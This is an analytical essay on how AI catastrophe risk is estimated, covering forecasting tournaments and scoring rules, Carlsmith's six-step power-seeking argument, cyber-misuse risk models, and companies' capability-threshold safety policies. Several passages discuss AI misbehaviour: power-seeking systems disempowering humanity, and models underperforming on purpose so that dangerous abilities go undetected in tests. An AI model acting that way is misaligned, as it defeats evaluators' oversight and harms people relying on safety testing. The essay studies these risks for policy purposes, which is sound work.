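The escape would multiply the sceptic's estimate by almost 50, because she had hardly expected it, and the worried forecaster's by about 1.6. The starting figures are still guesses, but by writing down these further probabilities, two people identify an observation that would bring their estimates closer, and they can't quietly reinterpret it afterwards. The adversarial collaboration suggests that such observations are hard to find in practice.

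### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

People accept superforecasters' judgments without a full explanation because these forecasters have good records. Compiling a record requires scoring forecasts, and the score should give forecasters no reason to misreport what they think. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes as the most common measure, is proper.

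Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event had a 10% chance and reported q would expect a penalty of 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is lowest when q is zero. Forecasters who believed catastrophe had a small probability would therefore do best to report zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so a forecaster who said 0% about something that then happened would receive an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsure forecasters therefore have an incentive to report the high end of their range. They are more accurate in a footnote, where they say that a proper rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%, the mean is 1.7%,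 far above the middle value of 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we would call her belief. But anyone calculating an expected loss needs the mean, so reporting 1.7% is not an exaggeration.

Their stronger claim is that no scoring rule could reveal who overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

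The figures are this large because F and G forecast *different* events in the thought experiment. F may get harder questions or unluckier outcomes, and that luck far outweighs his tiny advantage. If G's floor is ε (here 0.01), F's average advantage is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so luck shifts the average of N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). N therefore has to grow like 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, before the advantage shows.

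A tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then make identical forecasts on 99% of them and receive identical scores, so luck on those questions cancels out. Only events with a true probability p below ε matter. Under the logarithmic score, G's average extra penalty on such an event is roughly

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Averaged over values of p from 0 to ε, this comes to ε/4. Such events make up a fraction ε of the questions, so F's average advantage per question is ε²/4. The difference between their scores varies mainly because a rare event occasionally happens and G, who gave it the higher probability, gains. Its standard deviation per question works out at about ε/2. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. He has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

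N = (1.645 × 2/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε²

For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. The same calculation for the Brier score gives 8.1/ε², or about 81,000. Most of these questions are wasted, because F and G agree on them. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, they need a hundredth as many.

Even fewer forecasts are needed if the events almost never happen. If each of 300 independent events had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a forecaster who gives each of 300 such events a 1% chance and sees none of them happen has probably been overestimating.

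| Test of a forecaster who never goes below 1% | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions, as in the thought experiment | 100 million (logarithmic) or 1 trillion (Brier) |
| Same questions, with probabilities from 0% to 100% | About 100,000 |
| Same questions, all about events below 1% | About 1,000 |
| Events that almost never happen | About 300 without an occurrence |

Three hundred questions is less than twice the number in the 2022 tournament. They would have to be fairly independent, so asking about the same disaster on 300 consecutive days wouldn't count. Smaller probabilities take more questions to test. Rejecting a forecast of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions where the disaster doesn't happen, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. So a tournament could realistically expose someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, but not someone who says one in 100,000.

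The organisers would also have to score the rare events separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that Brier scores give too much weight to questions about fairly common events. If all the scores go into one average, G could beat F just by forecasting elections slightly better.

AI forecasters could answer 100,000 questions about past events, which no person could do, but such questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows in 2025 that the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Writing questions from old news stories creates another problem, because journalists rarely report that an unlikely event didn't happen. The test would then contain too many rare events that did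 occur, and a forecaster who overestimates the probability of such events would score too well.

### Whether skill carries over

A forecaster could pass the test on 300 rare events and still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would become more worried about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections need not extend to a very different task. This problem is more serious than having too few forecasts, since organisers can add questions but can't test forecasters on human extinction.

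The tournament allows a partial check. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with those answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, none statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had consistently given lower estimates of extinction, that would have been a reason to trust the low estimates.

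The check was not sensitive enough to detect a moderate correlation, because with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score a good deal. Many questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants' forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. They did far better than educated members of the public, so they had some skill, but the questions may not have tested the kind needed to judge AI catastrophe.

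Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of AI systems' mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
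| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because all four reflect the same rapid progress, so we can't multiply the probabilities in each column. Doing so would suggest that the experts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If we treat the outcomes as a single result, the experts gave it between two and four times the probability. That is still a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that, if we trust either group on extinction from AI, we should trust the forecasting specialists.

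The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also predicted a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and their forecast was less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts may simply expect their own fields to advance quickly, an expectation that was more accurate for AI than for carbon capture.

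More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer could be further evidence about who understands the pace of AI development, but it would be much weaker evidence about who can judge the danger, because people who agree on when such systems will arrive can still disagree about what will happen next.

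Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, doesn't solve this problem either. Participants who scored better gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, and the method has worked in other settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But skill at predicting others' forecasts is a sign of accuracy only if those forecasts are related to the truth, and nobody has shown that they are for extinction from AI.

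### From unreliable estimates to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for saying that no one can justify a figure like 3%. The policy conclusion they draw from this is less well supported. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible, or that restricting AI development is "unnecessary" and would probably increase the risk, as the essay maintains.

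Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They add that if someone proposed restrictions based on a *low* estimate, that estimate would deserve the same scrutiny. This position is coherent, but it treats inaction as neutral. Someone who fears being killed by an AI system could equally say that the government is exposing her to danger based on beliefs she reasonably rejects. The principle of justification doesn't determine whether her claim or that of a company that wants to release its model should prevail.

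Rejecting every estimate also doesn't entitle a government to assume that the probability is low. If an official thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 5% or 0.001%, and she bases decisions on expected losses, she should act as though it were about 2.5%. She could rightly object that the equal weights are made up, but she would need other made-up weights to reach a negligible figure.

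Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are less sweeping than their title. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which a track record is meaningful, and they ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. They also want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The same reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. How to act when estimates disagree this much is a separate question, but a government can't apply either requirement without deciding which probabilities to include in the range.

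## Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A forecaster who can't put a single probability on an AI catastrophe may find it easier to judge the steps that would lead to one. She lists the events that would all have to happen, estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. This is decomposition. For three steps A, B and C, the calculation is

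P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Any error comes from the list of steps or from the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

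| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
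| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but his note gave only the new total. Small increases in several steps can double the product. If the first five probabilities had been 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the result would have been 10%, with no step changed by more than 11 percentage points.

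He acknowledged that the figure was unstable. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. So the 5.1% in the table is falsely precise, and readers can infer little more from even "5%" than that he thought the risk was neither negligible nor likely.

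### How the product can go wrong

Carlsmith also set out the main objections to his method, which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". One is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose a forecaster thinks that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 25%. But if the first step happens, the chance that control is hard rises from 50% to 80%, which raises the chance of the second step to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The chance of both steps is therefore 50% × 68% = 34%. With six steps, the same mistake can make a much larger difference.

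People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step can't give a six-step catastrophe more than 53%, or a twenty-step one more than 12%, even if every step is practically certain. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is fairly weak, because he had grown used to the six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent. He also points out that it can be easier to overlook how many things have to happen when the list is short, which would make the estimate too high.

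This reluctance doesn't always make a forecast more optimistic. If the forecaster lists six things that must go right for humanity to stay in control, and gives each of them 80%, she gets a 26% chance of success and a 74% chance of failure. Her answer can therefore depend on which outcome she chooses to break into steps.

The last objection is that a catastrophe can happen by a route that isn't on the list. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. He accepts that his product is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, so his figure isn't a complete p(doom).

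### Finding the step people disagree about

Carlsmith gave numbers mainly to encourage "productive disagreement". Two people who put the risk at 5% and 30% can compare their steps and find out where they differ. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey that shows how this can work. The survey drew 42 responses from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of them from people who called themselves at least marginally expert. It used a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic.

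Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7% for the whole group and 29.6% for the experts. On five of the six steps, the two groups' averages were within seven percentage points of each other. The exception was whether an AI that had begun to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity, which the whole group put at 57.0% and the experts at 75.9%. Using the experts' average for that step in the whole group's calculation raises the result from 18.7% to 24.9%, more than half the way to the experts' figure. To understand their disagreement, these groups would do better to discuss whether people could contain such an AI than whether companies have incentives to build it.

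This only works if people understand the steps the same way. The essay acknowledges that respondents had different ideas about what "alignment" meant, so some of the apparent agreement on that step could be accidental.

The survey also offers some support for the worry that multiplying steps gives low answers. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2% for the whole group and 39.1% for the experts, both higher than the product. The differences are modest, though, and don't show which method is more accurate.

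### Six steps with uncertain probabilities

So far each step has had a single probability, but a forecaster may be very unsure what it is. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the six probabilities are independent, there are 64 equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the mean |
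|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |

The mean probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median is 0.07%, about a twentieth of that, because most combinations contain several unlikely steps, and each one cuts the product to a ninth of what it would be if that step were likely. More than half of the mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step is likely.

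Now suppose the six probabilities are either all 90% or all 10%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control. The probability of catastrophe is then 53% (0.9⁶) in the first case and one in a million (0.1⁶) in the second. The mean is 27%, 17 times as high as before, although the forecaster is just as unsure about each step. There is no single median, because any value between the two divides the cases equally.

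The mean is the forecaster's overall probability of a catastrophe, so it is the right figure for a bet or an expected loss. The median is the risk in a typical case. If the median is 0.07%, she will probably find that the risk is small once she learns which case she is in, but she would be badly wrong to bet at those odds before then.

### The 1.6% in "Dissolving AI Risk"

The headline estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is also 1.6%, but this is a coincidence, because it is a different kind of average. The author entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AGI. He argues that forecasters overestimate the risk because they overlook how uncertain each step is.

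To include that uncertainty, he had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps separately, then multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting the 5,000 products to odds, multiplying those together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability.

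Two choices help make this figure low. The first is mixing different respondents' answers, which treats the steps as independent and so separates the answers of people who are pessimistic or optimistic about every step. The second is using the geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to very small products. In a discussion of the essay, the author also reported the ordinary mean and the results of multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

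| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The choice of average affects the result more than mixing different people's answers does. Switching to the ordinary mean raises the result six- or sevenfold, while keeping each person's answers together less than doubles it. With both changes, the result is slightly above the Future Fund's 15%.

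The essay describes its products as different worlds that we might be living in, so the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, not their geometric mean. In the example where six steps are all high or all low together, the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 0.1%, even though there is an even chance that the risk is 53%. There is a case for using the geometric mean to pool several people's forecasts of the same event, because it treats 99% and 99.99% as substantially different forecasts.

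The author took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A mean can mislead when the quantity being estimated is the number of civilisations. If there is an even chance of ten billion or none, the mean is five billion, but finding none wouldn't be surprising. The AI calculation instead averages a probability, and the mean of an uncertain probability is the overall probability of the event.

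The essay is more convincing when it claims that the risk is probably below 3%, because that claim is about the median. Its main practical advice, to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, doesn't depend on the headline either. If most of the danger lies in a few combinations, as in the table of 64, learning that we are not in one of them would be very valuable. But a survey of 42 people measures the range of their opinions, and the author acknowledges that if those opinions are wrong, his result will be wrong to the same extent.

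### A risk model for cyberattacks

Engineers have long used decomposition to assess nuclear power stations, and some researchers now want AI companies to do the same. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
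3. Estimate those factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose evidence about AI systems, such as benchmark scores, that bears on each factor.
5. Ask experts how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor at random many times and produces a range of results.

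For attacks, the calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would be about $101 million a year, because the increases multiply. A model that included only the increase in the chance of success would give $30 million.

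The method also allows for alternative routes. If a deceptive email has a 30% chance of getting an attacker into a network, and a software flaw has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Any route that nobody has listed gets a probability of zero unless modellers add a "leak" term, which Murray and colleagues left out for simplicity.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. These nine covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts, and a human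 expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower, so moderate disagreements about the factors can produce a very large disagreement about the total.

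The models' estimates of the risk from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies were lower with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large decrease in the total risk. Part of the decrease was probably an artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the no-AI estimates. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if the typical value stays the same.

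These models represent consistently pessimistic experts better than *Dissolving* did, because each simulation takes all its values from one expert. They still don't connect the chance that an attack succeeds to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably attack if attacks worked more often.

### Measured and judged inputs

Only some of the numbers that go into the cyber models are measurements.

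| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI's benchmark scores | Measured |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Partly measured, using incident data and case studies, with gaps filled by judgment |
| Which benchmark to use for each factor | Judged |
| How much a given score changes each factor | Judged by human or simulated experts |
| Attackers' access to the AI | Assumed to be complete, with no working safeguards |

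The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people. Yet the largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in the amateur email-fraud scenario, where deception matters most. The simulated experts based that increase on what they believed AI could do with personalised emails, so the benchmark score was little more than a label for the AI's general ability.

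The incident data also have gaps, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and companies may hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. This makes the chance of success hard to measure even without AI. The "best AI" setting also goes out of date quickly. It assumed an AI that solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in February 2025, had solved only about 20% and 5%.

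Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. That advice seems right. One human expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less danger from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones.

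The researchers have tested the method mainly for consistency. In one trial, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. The simulated experts also gave similar answers whichever of the two benchmark scores the researchers used to describe the same AI. These checks are useful, but the methodology paper acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Neither paper compares any prediction with what attackers later did.

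Such a comparison should be much easier for ransomware than for human extinction, where a forecaster could wait decades for a single result. One of the models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a company's files and threatens to publish them. Security firms could look for that increase, but they would have trouble proving that AI caused it, since defences, criminal tactics and AI all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues therefore also plan to publish predictions before controlled studies in which some participants have AI and others don't.

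Some early evidence counts against the espionage result. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. One campaign can't show that total losses from espionage rose, but this one makes it less plausible that AI mainly hindered skilled attackers.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

The cyber models use Bayesian networks to combine their factors. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the states of the variables that point to it. In the example where controlling AI is either hard or easy, the difficulty would be one variable, with arrows to both steps. If a forecaster entered that the first step had happened, the network would raise the probability that control is hard to 80%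 and the probability of the second step to 68%. The forecaster would not have to do this updating in her head, where people tend to make mistakes.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to use these networks to decide when an AI system makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. They object that many companies' thresholds rely only on benchmarks or on narrow threat scenarios. A network could combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks and reports of real ones, and researchers could update it with new evidence. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. AI can make these messages more convincing, tailor them to the victim and send far more of them, but it can also help detect them, so a network has to include both effects.

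A Bayesian network can't correct a poor probability table, and a missing arrow has the same effect as assuming independence. Jackson and colleagues' network could show how new evidence changes the estimated harm from phishing, but they don't propose a single threshold, so a company or regulator would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

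## Capability tiers

Many AI companies set limits on what a model can do, which they can test before anyone gets hurt, and put off deciding how much harm is acceptable. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. Capability tiers are ranked levels of ability, each starting at a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies based on such thresholds.

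These policies work only if AI ability can be ranked from lower to higher, tests reveal it, risk rises with it, and companies can match safeguards to it.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

The procedure is easiest to follow in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) because the company works backwards from the harm it wants to prevent.

1. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.
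2. For each one, they work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level.
3. They choose tests that indicate how close a model is to that level, and set an alert threshold lower down.
4. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how far it still is from the critical level, and the company draws up a response.
5. When a model reaches the critical level, the company protects it against theft and misuse, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

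The alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level that a model can't pass both between two rounds of tests. Suppose the critical level is solving 80% of a set of tasks, and models gain up to 15 percentage points between rounds. An alert threshold of 65% then gives a warning in time. But if a new training method adds 30 points, a model that scored 60% in the last round will score 90% in the next, and the warning will come too late.

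Google DeepMind can also reset the alert threshold if a model reaches it but the experts judge that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable. This can be sensible, since a test may turn out to be easier than the real task. But it means that a test score alone doesn't commit the company to anything.

### The levels at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also link dangerous abilities to safeguards, but they cover different dangers and use different kinds of level.

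| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Separate thresholds, no numbered series | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Dangers covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
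| What follows | Measures Anthropic plans to take alone, and stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Protection against theft and misuse, then a decision on the remaining risk |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Google DeepMind added its Tracked levels in April 2026 to identify significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level.

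Anthropic used to rank its safeguards in a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but now uses the term only for safeguards already in place. ASL-3, for example, includes automated filters on conversations about weapons, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against model theft.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy directly covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which led OpenAI to place Astra at its highest level. Anthropic might deal with a model that had the same hacking skills under other policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that earlier versions of the policy listed cyberattacks only as a subject under assessment, and that Anthropic removed even that in February 2026 without explanation. They suggest that the company may have come to think such attacks are unlikely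 to be catastrophic.

### Models that are uneven across skills

Giving a whole model a single capability level makes sense only if models improve at everything together. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn that ability tests can miss risks from "jagged" models, which are strong in some skills and weak in others.

| Skill | Model X | Model Y |
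|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biology | 90 | 60 |
| Long-term planning | 40 | 60 |
| Learning new tasks | 50 | 60 |

Whether model X or model Y belongs in the higher tier depends on how the three skills combine. Only Y is dangerous if building a weapon takes a score of at least 55 in all three, but only X is dangerous if a score of 80 in any one of them is enough.

Google DeepMind's "smallest set of abilities" assumes that abilities combine in the first way. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that there may be no such set. They argue that deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough to develop an engineered pathogen, but so might a strong ability to learn arbitrary skills, or to plan and delegate. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent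 AI.

Companies can reduce the problem by ranking models on one narrow ability at a time. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is clearly harder than finding known flaws in neglected software, so a ranking based on those tasks is fairly reliable. A ranking based on a general label such as "ASL-4 model" is much less reliable. Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", has moved toward the narrower approach and now treats each threshold separately.

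### What a low score shows

If a model writes a working attack on a secure system, it clearly can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may not have found the best way to prompt the model, later users may give it better tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

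A low score is less reassuring the more often the test misses dangerous models. Suppose one in ten new models has reached a capability threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A model that the test doesn't flag has a 2.3% chance of being over the threshold. If models learned to hide their abilities, so that the test flagged only 20% of those over the threshold, that chance would be 8.6%, barely below the 10% chance before the test.

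Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' policies and found that none adequately allowed for such misses. They also object that the companies guard against foreseeable dangers but say little about others. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues think this lack of understanding is a reason for more caution, since a danger that nobody understands could be large. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including from unknown causes, and how much it would accept.

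Some of the details are out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed policies from early 2025 or before, and Google DeepMind now has a critical level for manipulation. Anthropic publishes an overall risk assessment, but it uses words such as "low" rather than a number. One objection to Collman and colleagues' demand for a number is that a company might invent one. But companies can partly measure how often tests miss a dangerous ability. A company could train a model to hide a known ability, then count how often testers who haven't been told about the ability find it. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require this.

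#### When a company can't tell

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and decided that the model was Critical.

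Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026 about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model had not, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of what crossing the threshold would have required.

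OpenAI treated its model as possibly above the threshold, while Anthropic treated its model as below the threshold but took an extra precaution. OpenAI's approach is safer if the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the harm. Placing every doubtful model at Critical also changes what the level means, because it then covers both models that have shown the ability and models that nobody has shown to lack it, which is a form of range compression.

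### Whether risk rises with ability

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a plan for the company's safety work in *The Checklist* (2024). He divided the future into three periods based on how capable Anthropic's best models are. The first models to match people at remote work would need ASL-4 safeguards, and substantially superhuman models would need ASL-5. Bowman acknowledged that this structure "bakes in the assumption" that risk and ability rise together fairly predictably. He added that the ASLs represented how much protection a model needs, so they were not guaranteed to correspond to its ability.

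A capability tier can describe how much protection a model needs or what the model can do. A tier based on protection follows risk by definition, but an ability test can't place a model in it without a further argument about risk. A test alone can place a model in a tier based on ability, but that tier may not follow risk.

One reason a model in a higher capability tier may not pose more risk is that fewer attackers may have access to it. Suppose a model in a high tier gives an attacker a 4% chance of success, and a model in a lower tier gives a 1% chance. The company with the stronger model checks its users, and only two attackers a year get through. The weaker model is free to download, and 50 attackers a year use it. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.08 a year for the stronger model and 0.5 for the weaker one, a rank reversal in which the lower-tier model is about six times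 as dangerous.

Companies partly allow for this by assessing a model's capabilities first and its safeguards afterwards. But the danger from an unchanged model can still grow. Caputo and colleagues note that this can happen when a new malicious group with the skill to use the model appears, or when someone finds a new way past its safeguards. A low capability score may also not reflect what the model might do on its own, which depends on its goals as well as its skills.

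#### Tiers based on expected harm

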